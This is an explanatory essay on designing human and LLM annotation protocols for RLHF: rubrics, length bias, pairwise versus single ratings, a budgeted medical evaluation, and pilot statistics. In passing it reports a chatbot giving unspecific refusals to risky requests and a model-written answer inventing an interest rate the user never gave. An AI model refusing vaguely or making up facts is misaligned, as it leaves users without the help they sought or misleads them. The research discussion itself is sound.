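Which judgment to trust also depends on why the developer is asking annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles they can have. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative group whose decision counts because of who they are.

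Coyne uses these roles to decide whom to recruit, what to ask them, how to check their work and how to combine their verdicts. The roles can also help settle a disagreement between formats. The examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last column extends his argument.

| Role | Example | Judgment to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Extending the designers' judgment** | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | The one closer to what the designers decide after careful thought |
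| **Evidence about facts** | Whether a medication dose is correct | The one that is more often right when the true answer is known |
| **Evidence about a community's views** | Whether repeating offensive words from popular music is offensive | The one made in conditions closer to those in which the community would meet the answer |
| **Authority** | Whether to take a stance on a politically controversial question | The one made under a procedure that the group accepted in advance |

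If annotators only extend the designers' judgment, the designers may overrule them and choose a format because it gives the results they want. According to Coyne, OpenAI took this view of annotators in an early project, when its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But if annotators have authority, designers who switch formats because they dislike the annotators' verdict take that authority away. Coyne makes the same complaint about developers who recruit people to represent a community and then remove those who disagree with the designers.

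On factual questions, adding annotators doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. A majority is more reliable than one person only if each person is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. If each annotator has a 40% chance of spotting which dose is wrong, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Coyne therefore recommends choosing annotators for their expertise when the judgment requires it.

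A single overall verdict mixes all these roles. Coyne quotes an instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether annotators should apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. He recommends collecting a separate judgment of each quality, using a procedure suited to it. When qualities conflict, someone must still decide how much each one counts. Coyne says that the designers or a representative group could also make this decision, or it could be based on evidence.

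### Setting a target weight

A developer can set a target weight for each quality before choosing a format, as follows:

1. Describe how the quality affects a user who sees only this answer, both while reading it and after acting on it.
2. Decide who has the knowledge or the right to say how much that effect matters.
3. Express the weight as a trade against another quality. For example, decide how much friendliness would make up for leaving out the soak.
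4. Write a few pairs of answers that involve this trade, and record which answer should win and by roughly how much.
5. Choose the format that comes closest to these targets.

Designers compare alternatives when they set the targets, so they can exaggerate small differences just as annotators do. Hsee and Zhang recount a similar criticism that researchers who study fairness pay too much attention to details consumers barely notice, because the researchers compare scenarios that consumers meet one at a time. For qualities that matter only while someone is reading, designers should therefore base the target on reactions from people who saw only one answer. For correctness and completeness, they should base it on what happens to people who act on the answer. Length should have a target of zero, or slightly less, once completeness and depth are held constant.

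The invented numbers from the earlier worked example show how to use such a target. Polish contributed 0.3 in both formats, while completeness contributed 0.2 in isolation and 0.9 side by side. Suppose the designers decide that completeness should count twice as much as polish. It counts two thirds as much in isolation, which is a third of the target, and three times as much side by side, which is one and a half times the target. Side-by-side evaluation gives completeness too much weight, but it comes closer to the target and picks the right answer.

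Suppose that a factual error should count five times as much as polish. With the earlier numbers, the error counts a third as much as polish when annotators judge each answer alone, and two thirds as much when they judge the answers side by side. Annotators pick the answer with the error in both formats, so the developer has to change something other than the format.

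## Choosing a feedback protocol

Changing the number of answers on screen won't help an annotator who can't spot the error in either of them. A feedback protocol also settles what else annotators see, who they are, how long they get and what happens to their judgments. A developer can make these decisions in the following order:

1. List the qualities that matter to users and set a target weight for each.
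2. For each quality, find out what keeps annotators from giving it that weight.
3. Choose a remedy for that obstacle.
4. Decide in advance how to combine the separate judgments.

| Obstacle | Typical qualities | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators see the quality but can't grade it** | Completeness, depth | A second answer, or a standard shown with a single answer |
| **Annotators don't notice its true value** | Correctness, unwarranted certainty | Source evidence, expert annotators, more time |
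| **Comparison gives it too much weight** | Length, formatting, possibly confident tone | Answers of similar length, a score for each answer before the choice, statistical correction |
| **None** | Fluency, obvious harm, explicit instructions | Isolated ratings are enough |

The right row depends on the annotator. Suppose a user asks a medical assistant whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, weaken several common blood pressure drugs, and harm the kidneys when taken with some of them. A pharmacist would know that an answer should mention the kidneys and would notice that "ibuprofen doesn't affect blood pressure" is false, but an office worker might miss both.

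### A second answer or an outside standard

An annotator who can't tell whether an answer is complete needs a standard to judge it by. A second answer can provide one, but so can reference information, as one sentence about distortion did in the CD player experiment. For chatbot answers, this information can be scored examples (answers to other requests, with an expert's scores), a reference answer (an expert's own answer to the same request) or a rubric (a list of specific criteria). The table applies all three to the kettle question.

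| | Second answer | Scored examples | Reference answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One answer leaves out the soak** | Shows the gap if it includes the soak | No help | Shows the gap | Shows the gap if it lists the soak |
| **Both answers leave out the second boil** | No help | No help | Shows the gap | Shows the gap if it lists the boil |
| **An answer is unusually detailed** | Shows this relative to one other answer | Show this | Shows this relative to an expert's answer | No help |
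| **An answer adds a good tip that nobody foresaw** | Makes the tip stand out | No help | Makes the tip stand out, perhaps as a mistake | Gives no credit for it |

Scored examples teach annotators the usual range of quality, which helps with depth. They can't teach anyone which steps descaling a kettle requires.

Rubrics have the best recent evidence. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most requests ended up with four to six criteria, some of which were requirements the user hadn't spelled out, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

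The table shows how often LLM judges picked the better answer.

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric written by a model | Rubric written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Even a short rubric made Gemini 3 Flash more accurate. It was right 56.4% of the time without a rubric, 75.4% with two of the experts' criteria and 85.3% with eight.

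Two experienced human annotators also judged 100 of the pairs. They were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. They never judged without a rubric, so the gap may be due as much to harm from bad rubrics as to help from good ones. They also saw both answers throughout, so the experiment shows that criteria strongly affect people's choices even in a comparison, but it doesn't show that a rubric can replace the second answer.

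The gains are probably smaller on ordinary answers. *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers research questions from 75 fields, compared an LLM judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. Rubrics narrowed the gap from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, model-written rubrics missed about half or more of the experts' criteria. One user asked how much 120,000 in savings would yield over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded the arithmetic in an answer that made up a rate of 3%. Rubrics can therefore make honesty much easier to judge, but a badly written one can penalize it.

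Yet model-written rubrics cost far less than expert-written ones. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes to write each rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 wrote one for about two cents, and the study reports no loss of agreement on rankings. It evaluated clinical documentation, which follows conventions that appear often in training data. That may explain why model-written rubrics did better there than on Zhang and colleagues' requests, which often depend on an unstated need.

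Experts don't always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the judgments they made with such criteria. The rate was 19.2% for criteria about hedging and 30.0% for criteria about seeking missing information. Experts also disagree without rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), two experts who compared the same pair of research reports agreed 71.4% of the time.

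Adding up the scores for each criterion improves agreement between raters, because some of the errors cancel out. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that human raters of student work agreed more on overall performance than on single criteria. In its medical tasks, only 32 of 72 criteria reached even tentatively acceptable agreement.

Efforts to make annotators agree can also produce judgments that make little sense. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who worked hard to make raters agree about violence on television, with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll advise against defining vague concepts exhaustively and recommend practice rounds with feedback instead. Scored examples would suit such rounds, though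 none of these rubric studies tested whether such examples improve annotators' judgments.

Reference answers are used regularly, but there is less evidence for them. Cohere checks its models' answers about workplace policies and technical documents against answers from human annotators, which shows that the method is practical but not that it improves judgments. The closest test with people is the 2021 experiment in which crowdworkers did a better job of judging AI-written stories when they had a human story beside them. A reference answer may also lead an annotator to mark down a good answer that solves the problem differently, for example by descaling the kettle with citric acid.

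A rubric or reference answer is the better choice when an expert can say in advance what an answer must contain, especially if annotators will judge many answers to the same request. It also lets annotators catch omissions that two answers share. A second answer for comparison suits open-ended requests, such as a wedding speech, where nobody can list the required content in advance. If completeness matters a great deal, annotators can use both.

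### Helping annotators find errors

An annotator given a criterion such as "the facts are correct" still has to work out which facts are wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of helping people do this. Their raters judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and the researchers varied how much of this each group saw.

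The main results cover 280 sentences the fact-checker had been unsure about. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw the search results and quotations, but not the reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time.

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Search results and quotations** | More accurate | No significant change |
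| **Quotations, reasoning and verdict** | Much more accurate | Less accurate |
| **Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts** | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning tended to accept them, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The opposing arguments may have failed because raters ignored them. They were also a limited form of debate, since neither side could reply to the other. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier research that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

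In a later round, raters from the same pool were 82.7% accurate without help on all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than no help at all. A developer who keeps the same annotators for months may need to withdraw an aid that worked at first.

Another way to help people is to show them an AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the 37.7% the AI reached alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong, so people gained mostly by adopting good suggestions.

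Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each question into smaller ones and pass on those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but made no difference in three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the AI had divided up the topic of the conversation rather than the question of whether someone was deceiving. A developer who wants annotators to judge honesty can't assume smaller questions will help.

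AI-written critiques have a similar record. Jain and colleagues' summary of the research describes CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that points out flaws in AI output. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. AI critics that report more real problems also tend to report more false ones.

Whether annotators should see an AI's verdict depends on whether they or the AI are more reliable. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed legal cases with or without AI recommendations. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every legal requirement, and reviewers gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice. On Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences, the AI was less accurate than the raters, so deferring to it was a poor strategy.

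*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators had a weak tendency to avoid work by leaving errors in AI suggestions unreported. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. A simple but untested countermeasure is to make approving a suggestion as much work as correcting it, for example by requiring a quotation from a source for either verdict.

Checking facts takes time. Jain and colleagues' raters checked about 14 difficult sentences an hour, or more than four minutes each. The crowdworkers who missed so many false statements in 2023 had less than three minutes for two whole answers. Having more raters per item also helped. A majority vote of about five unaided raters was right on 80.6% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individuals. But extra raters don't help with errors that most of them miss, so one physician is better than five office workers at spotting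 a dangerous dose.

When two answers make claims about the same facts, annotators can also look at both while marking the errors in each. Song and colleagues found that translators agreed most with this method. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25 for Chinese to English and 0.36 for English to German, compared with 0.22 and 0.23 when translators marked errors in one translation at a time. When translators only chose the better translation, alpha was 0.24 for both language pairs. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it left no record of what was wrong.

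### Limiting the influence of length and style

The most direct way to keep annotators from choosing an answer for its length is to show them answers of similar length. Zhang and colleagues counted a worse answer as misleading if it was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, and a developer could use the same ratio to screen out pairs. But complete answers often need to be longer, so if the developer keeps only pairs of equal length, annotators will rarely see a complete answer next to a thin one, which is the contrast that helps them notice completeness. It is therefore better to match length in only some pairs, and to use those to learn what annotators prefer when the answers don't differ much in length.

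A second precaution is to have annotators judge each answer before they compare. Cohere evaluated its Command A model this way. Annotators saw a request and two answers in random order, and worked through three steps:

1. They scored the quality of each answer separately, from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect).
2. They could label common kinds of failure.
3. They said whether one answer was slightly or much better, or declared a tie.

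A round covered about 800 requests and involved 65 annotators on average. To score an answer, annotators must consider it as a whole, and the labels record some of the reasons for their choice. But annotators saw both answers from the start, whereas PREPAIR seems to have worked mainly because it hides one of them. A developer can easily adapt Cohere's procedure by revealing the second answer only after the annotator has scored the first. Each answer should come first in half the tasks.

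The third option is to let annotators choose freely and remove the effect of length afterwards. Chatbot Arena's style control does this for a ranking of chatbots, where each chatbot has a single strength score. The effect is harder to remove from a reward model because its input is the whole answer, so it can learn to score longer answers higher even if the formula has a separate term for length.

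Rubric scores offer a way around this. The developer picks out pairs that are equally complete and correct according to the rubric, and counts how often the longer answer wins. If it wins 60% of the time, length is worth

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

points on the Bradley-Terry scale for a typical difference in length. The developer can subtract that amount from the longer answer's reward, in proportion to the difference. Without the rubric, the estimate would also include the value of the useful things that longer answers tend to contain, and the correction would penalize completeness. Even with it, the extra length may hold some merit that the rubric doesn't list.

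### Which second answer to show

The answer chosen for comparison affects what annotators judge, even if the instructions stay the same. Suppose an answer about ibuprofen correctly warns of an interaction with blood pressure tablets but doesn't mention the kidneys. It looks incomplete next to an answer that does mention them. If the other answer denies the interaction, annotators have to decide which is right. If the other answer is half as long, the first may simply look thorough. An answer from a different model or an expert is better for exposing omissions and mistakes than another from the same model, which is likely to share them.

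Ghosh and colleagues developed a measure of how easily people can tell two models' answers to a request apart. It compares several answers from each model, and in simplified notation reads

separability = max(s_AA, s_BB) − s_AB

where s_AA is the average similarity among model A's own answers, s_BB the same for model B, and s_AB the average similarity between the two models' answers. If each model's answers resemble one another closely (0.8) but not the other model's (0.5), separability is 0.3, and people's preferences should be fairly stable. If s_AB is 0.75, separability is only 0.05, and the result may depend on which two answers happened to come up. In their experiments, annotators more consistently preferred one model on requests with high separability.

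However, the measure compares wording, and the size of a difference in wording may not reflect its importance. Two answers about ibuprofen could be nearly identical except that one says "safe" and the other "not safe". To make differences in completeness visible, a developer could instead generate a dozen answers, score them with a rubric, and choose two with different scores but similar length and format.

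Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, show mathematically that a Bradley-Terry reward model learns best from pairs of answers that are fairly close in quality. If one answer wins almost every time, the choices reveal little about the size of the gap. But they also assume, plausibly, that annotators make more mistakes on closer pairs, so pairs with a small but visible difference are a sensible compromise. They also find no inherent advantage in comparing answers to the same request. That is true for fitting scores, but an answer to a different request can't remind an annotator of something the first answer left out.

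Some developers show annotators three or more answers at once. This produces labels quickly, but *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that ranking becomes mentally demanding as the list grows. A third answer can also change which of the other two answers an annotator prefers. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the preference reversals between joint and separate evaluation.

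The best-known effect of this kind involves a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the other two but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose annotators are torn between a long, complete answer and a short, clear one. If they also see an equally long but less complete answer, the complete one will look better by comparison, and they may choose it more often. A developer who shows more than two answers should therefore vary which ones appear together.

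### Combining the judgments

Separate judgments are useful only if they stay separate until the developer combines them. The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where each s is an answer's score on one quality and each w is the weight the developer has chosen. The scores first need a common scale, because a point on a 1-to-7 rating and a point on the Bradley-Terry scale aren't comparable. One solution is to divide each score by its typical spread among answers to the same request. The developer can then adjust the weights until the formula picks the right winner in the example pairs that set the target weights.

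In a weighted sum, strength on one quality can make up for weakness on another. Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question has ten criteria, one of which is a warning about the interaction. A friendly, thorough answer without the warning meets the other nine. A plainer answer with the warning meets seven in total. If all the criteria count equally, the first answer scores higher, 0.9 to 0.7. If the warning is worth five points and the others one point each, the plainer answer scores higher, 11 points to 9.

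The alternative is a strict requirement, where strengths elsewhere can't make up for a failure. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, contrasts its own scoring, which works this way, with HealthBench, where strengths can make up for gaps. Strict requirements are attractive for dangerous errors but sensitive to annotators' mistakes. If annotators wrongly fail a good answer on 5% of the criteria, independently of one another, the answer passes two strict criteria 90% of the time, 11 criteria 57% of the time, and 30 criteria only 21% of the time. A developer should therefore reserve strict requirements for one or two criteria and have several people check each one.

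A single overall verdict can undo this work. Cohere's annotators scored each answer separately, but the published win rates use only their final preference, with a tie counting as half a win. If annotators noticed an omission but still chose the friendlier answer, the win rate would count only their choice. Fitting the weights to overall ratings causes the same problem less obviously. If completeness barely affects the ratings annotators give single answers, its fitted weight will be close to zero, however well the rubric measured it.

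Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with LLM judges. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but still chose that answer for its better explanation. In another case, a judge found that both answers failed an essential requirement and decided by counting the remaining criteria.

Cohere's safety tests show how much a ranking can change when one verdict covers both safety and quality. LLM judges found 80.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to risky requests safe, compared with 70.4% of Command A's. But in Cohere's test of "relative safety", Claude won only 26.4% of the comparisons with Command A. When both responses were equally safe, the judges picked the one of higher quality, and Cohere says that Claude often gave unspecific refusals. Both results are useful, but a reader who saw only the second would wrongly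 conclude that Claude produced unsafe content more often.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzed HelpSteer3 and found that plain choices already contain most of the information needed to recover annotators' overall preference, and that scores and written comments add only a little. This is a good reason to collect plain choices if the overall preference is the goal, but it doesn't help a developer who believes that this preference gives completeness the wrong weight.

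### A medical assistant on a fixed budget

Suppose a developer wants to evaluate a medical assistant on 200 requests, with two answers to each. The budget covers 200 hours from physicians at $100 an hour and 160 hours from trained lay annotators at $25 an hour, for a total of $24,000. The hourly rates and most of the task times are assumptions, but published projects give some idea of realistic values.

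| Task | What the judges see and do | Who does it | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing rubrics** | The request only | One physician writes for 18 minutes, another reviews for 12 | 100 | $10,000 |
| **Correctness and harm** | Both answers with source quotations, and a verdict on each answer | Two physicians, and a third where they disagree | 89 | $8,900 |
| **Completeness and honesty about uncertainty** | One answer and the rubric, with yes or no for each criterion | Three lay annotators, 4 minutes per answer | 80 | $2,000 |
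| **Clarity and tone** | One answer, rated from 1 to 7 | Five lay annotators, 2 minutes per answer | 67 | $1,675 |
| **Length** | A word count | Nobody | 0 | $0 |
| **Practice rounds** | Scored examples | Everyone | 24 | $1,425 |

Physicians get the tasks that require medical knowledge. They see both answers because a contradiction may alert them to an error, but they judge each one separately because both may be dangerous. At 12 minutes per pair, two physicians need 80 hours in total. If they disagree as often as HealthBench's physicians did, about 90 of the 400 answers go to a third physician, adding 9 hours. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used a similar arrangement, in which two physicians rated most of the items and another rated those without a majority. All ten physicians also rated a shared set of 200 items.

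Once the rubric exists, lay annotators can judge completeness. They can check whether the answer mentions the kidneys without knowing why the kidneys matter. The physicians can also add a criterion for honesty about uncertainty, such as whether the answer says that the risk depends on the type of tablet. To judge clarity and tone, each annotator sees only one of the two answers to a request, as a user would.

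The developer combines the results by rejecting any answer that the physicians find dangerous and scoring the rest with a weighted sum. Completeness gets more weight than tone, and length gets no weight.

The estimate for rubrics may be too low. The plan for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, allowed 60 physician-minutes for each case, with 30 to write it and 15 for each of two reviews, at a total cost of about 11,000 yen. At an hour per rubric, the same physician budget would cover about 130 requests instead of 200. Six minutes to check an answer is also tight, given how long Jain and colleagues' raters spent on single sentences. The six-minute figure assumes that physicians already know most of the facts and look up only a few.

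The main objection to this protocol is that it produces so little data. If a physician can choose the better of two answers in 10 minutes, 200 hours would yield 1,200 choices instead of full judgments on 200 pairs. For some purposes, such as learning which of two models physicians prefer overall, the 1,200 choices would be more useful.

But the rubrics become cheaper when reused. Evaluating the next version of the assistant on the same requests takes 89 physician-hours instead of 189. An LLM judge could also take over the yes-or-no checks. In *JHealthBench-L*, nearly 31,000 judgments by Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $29, while the lay annotators' checks in this example cost $2,000. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, LLM judges using expert-written rubrics picked the better answer in 73% to 85% of the difficult pairs. The developer could therefore have human annotators check only a sample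 of the answers and spend the savings on physicians' time for new requests.

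## Testing whether a protocol gives each quality enough weight

The protocol for the medical assistant relies on guesses, for example that physicians will catch a false claim in six minutes. A team can check these guesses in a pilot before it spends $24,000. The team plants faults in the answers that the pilot's annotators judge, so it knows what they should notice.

### Pairs with a known difference

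The team starts from one good answer to each request and edits it. For the kettle question, the edits might look like this.

| Edit | Example | What a good protocol should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Omission** | Leave out the hour's soak | Favor the complete answer |
| **Factual error** | Call limescale a kind of rust | Favor the correct answer |
| **Padding** | Add 60 words about how common limescale is | Give the extra words no credit |
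| **Polish** | Use a friendlier tone and smoother sentences | Give some credit |
| **Rewording** | Give the same content in other words | Produce a tie, or an even split |

The last row is a control, which shows how much annotators' judgments shift when nothing important has changed. The team should also reword one answer throughout in each of the other pairs. If they only delete one sentence, the two answers will match word for word everywhere else, and anyone who sees them side by side will spot the gap at once. Real answers differ in every sentence, so without the rewording the pilot will exaggerate how much comparison helps.

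Pairs that trade one quality against another are just as important. Most annotators will prefer an answer that includes the soak to the same answer without it. A developer needs to know whether they still prefer the complete answer when it is plainly written and the incomplete one is polished.

A recent experiment with lawyers shows why the edits should be separate. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, varying six qualities at once, including depth, precision and completeness. Practicing lawyers then either scored single answers against a rubric or chose between two. Their choices favored the answer written to the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for their rubric scores, and a typical choice took less than half as long as a score.

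But the better answers were also longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers beyond the 50% expected by chance. They add that length may be part of quality in legal work, which often requires attention to unusual cases. All six qualities improved together, so it is unclear which of them the lawyers rewarded. Choosing and scoring also differed in both the number of answers and the response scale, so either difference could explain the advantage of choosing.

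A pilot can avoid the problem by varying length separately from the other qualities. If a response can either have or lack completeness, correctness, padding and polish, each request has 16 possible versions of the response, and a balanced selection of eight is enough to estimate the four weights.

### Four groups of annotators

The team randomly assigns each annotator to one of four tasks: rating one answer, giving one answer a thumbs up or down, rating two answers, or choosing between two answers. Everyone gets the same guidelines and hourly pay. Annotators who see one answer at a time must never see two versions of an answer to the same request, since they could compare them from memory.

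The groups produce different kinds of data, so the team needs a common measure. One option is how often the better answer wins. For the groups that see one answer, the team pairs one person's judgment of the better answer with another person's judgment of the worse one, and counts a tie as half a win.

This measure can understate how much weight annotators give a quality when they rate with thumbs up or down. If 80% of annotators approve of the complete kettle answer and 70% approve of the incomplete one, 62% of pairings tie, and the complete answer's win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win. A low win rate may therefore reflect a coarse scale rather than annotators ignoring completeness.

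A team that can run only two groups should have both give ratings and vary only the number of answers shown. Otherwise it will repeat the lawyers' problem.

### Estimating the weights

A regression estimates how much each quality changes a rating while the others stay the same. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applied one to 29,347 answers in PRISM, where people rated up to four answers to the same request from 1 to 100. The model adjusts for the conversation, the chatbot that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. In effect, it compares answers to the same request rated by the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question can't distort the weights.

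An increase of one standard deviation in length was worth 5.56 points. Relevance to the request was worth 3.69 points, lists and headings 1.93, and phrases that urge caution only 0.05.

Chen and colleagues also let the weights vary with the situation, and found that length was worth 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in those without a set theme. The same technique can show how weights vary with the rating format, though not in PRISM, because everyone there rated several answers to the same request.

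PRISM also shows the advantage of planting differences between answers over measuring natural ones. PRISM counted numbers and capitalized words as a proxy for how informative an answer was, but this count had almost no relation to how factual people found the answers. Researchers who plant an error know it is there, so they don't need such a proxy.

For the two groups who give ratings, the team can fit

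s = α + β_C C + β_E E + β_L L + β_P P + F (φ + δ_C C + δ_E E + δ_L L + δ_P P) + ε

Here s is the rating, α is a baseline for each request and ε is the part of the rating the model doesn't explain. C is 1 if the answer includes every step, E is 1 if it is free of the planted error, L is 1 if it is padded and P is 1 if it is polished. All four are 0 otherwise. F is 0 for annotators who see one answer and 1 for those who see two, and φ allows for one group giving higher ratings overall.

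The weight of completeness is β_C when annotators see one answer and β_C + δ_C when they see two. The difference, δ_C, is the interaction between completeness and format. δ_C matters most here because β_C depends on how serious an omission the team planted. Both groups judge the same omission, so any difference in weight between them must come from the format or chance.

Suppose a pilot with ratings from 1 to 7 produces these coefficients, which are invented.

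| Quality | Weight, one answer shown (β) | Change when two are shown (δ) | Weight, two answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every step included** | 0.3 | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| **No planted error** | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Padding** | 0.1 | +0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Polish** | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Suppose also that each change has a margin of error of 0.2. Annotators who see only one answer rate the plain, complete answer 0.2 points below the polished, incomplete one. Annotators who see both rate it 0.4 points above the polished one. When they see both, completeness counts 1.8 times as much as polish, close to the target of twice as much that the designers had set.

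The same table shows that padding gained weight too, and an incomplete answer that is both polished and padded ties with the complete one at 0.9. The planted error lowers the score by at most 0.3 points, although the designers wanted it to count five times as much as polish. The change of 0.1 is within the margin of error, so showing a second answer may not have helped with errors at all.

To find out whether the two formats differ in the weight they give a quality, the team has to test the difference, δ, itself. A common mistake is to test each format separately and conclude that they differ because the weight is statistically significant in one and not in the other. This can happen even when the weights are as close as 0.3 and 0.25.

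The groups that choose or give a thumbs up need a version of the model that predicts probabilities, such as Bradley-Terry for choices. Its coefficients aren't in rating points, but their ratios can be compared across groups. If completeness has a coefficient of 1.1 and polish 0.6 in the choices, completeness again counts about 1.8 times as much, so the response scale has made little difference. Ratios become unreliable when the coefficient in the denominator is near zero.

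Asking annotators what they value is no substitute for these tests. PRISM's participants said in advance how important seven qualities were to them. On average, those who called a quality important gave no more weight than other participants did to the textual feature meant to capture it. They did give higher ratings to chatbots that other people found strong on that quality, so their statements had some relation to their ratings. But they hadn't been asked about length, which had the largest weight.

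### How many judgments a pilot needs

Suppose the plain, complete answer wins 50% of the time in one format, and the team wants to know whether it wins 60% in another. The usual formula for the number of pairs per format is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. With 0.5 and 0.6, n comes to 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so the team should plan for about 390 independent pairs in each format. To detect a shift from 50% to 55%, it would need about 1,560.

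Independent means that each judgment comes from a different person. In practice annotators judge many pairs each, and someone who loves a friendly tone will love it every time. The team should then multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per annotator and ρ is the correlation between one annotator's judgments. If each person judges 20 pairs and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The pilot then needs about 760 judgments per format, from 38 people. Annotators who see one answer at a time must supply twice as many, because every pair needs two ratings.

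The pairs should also cover many requests, because eight hundred judgments of the same kettle answers would reveal little about other requests. The calculation covers only one trade-off, so testing errors against polish as well takes another set of pairs.

These numbers are larger than many teams expect. Kraus and Kroll cite reviews finding that most language technology studies that report their sample size use too few participants. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small trial first and reading the disagreements to find unclear instructions. The team can use such a trial to fix the wording of the task, but 50 judgments are too few to show whether a weight has changed.

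### Repeating judgments in the same format

A pilot can measure how many verdicts would have differed even if the format had stayed the same, which Bansal and colleagues' experiment could not. To do this, the team has two separate panels judge the same pairs in each format.

Take one pair, and let p be the chance that a panel favors answer A in isolated ratings and q the chance that it does so side by side. Leaving ties aside, two panels that both rate in isolation disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two that both compare disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). One panel of each kind disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If we subtract the average of the first two from the third, what remains is exactly

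(p − q)²

If the format makes no difference, panels using different formats should disagree no more often than panels using the same format do on average. Suppose two rating panels disagree on 40% of pairs, two comparing panels on 30%, and a rating panel and a comparing panel on 36%. Noise accounts for 35 points, the average of 40 and 30, which leaves 1 point for the difference in format.

The formula also shows why disagreement is a poor measure of the effect of format. A shift from 50% to 60% in how often an answer wins adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, to the rate of disagreement, but over thousands of pairs it could change what a model learns. The regression can detect the shift because it uses the direction of each verdict as well as whether two verdicts match. The regression also helps to separate a change in weights from an increase in noise, which makes p and q differ too.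 If choices become more erratic in one format, all the coefficients for that format shrink together and their ratios stay roughly the same.

A second kind of repeat has the same person judge the same item again, to show how stable individual judgments are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 side-by-side choices after three days and favored the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this gap could be chance, but it would also fit with close pairs being harder to judge. The researchers then tested their models only on the clearer choices.

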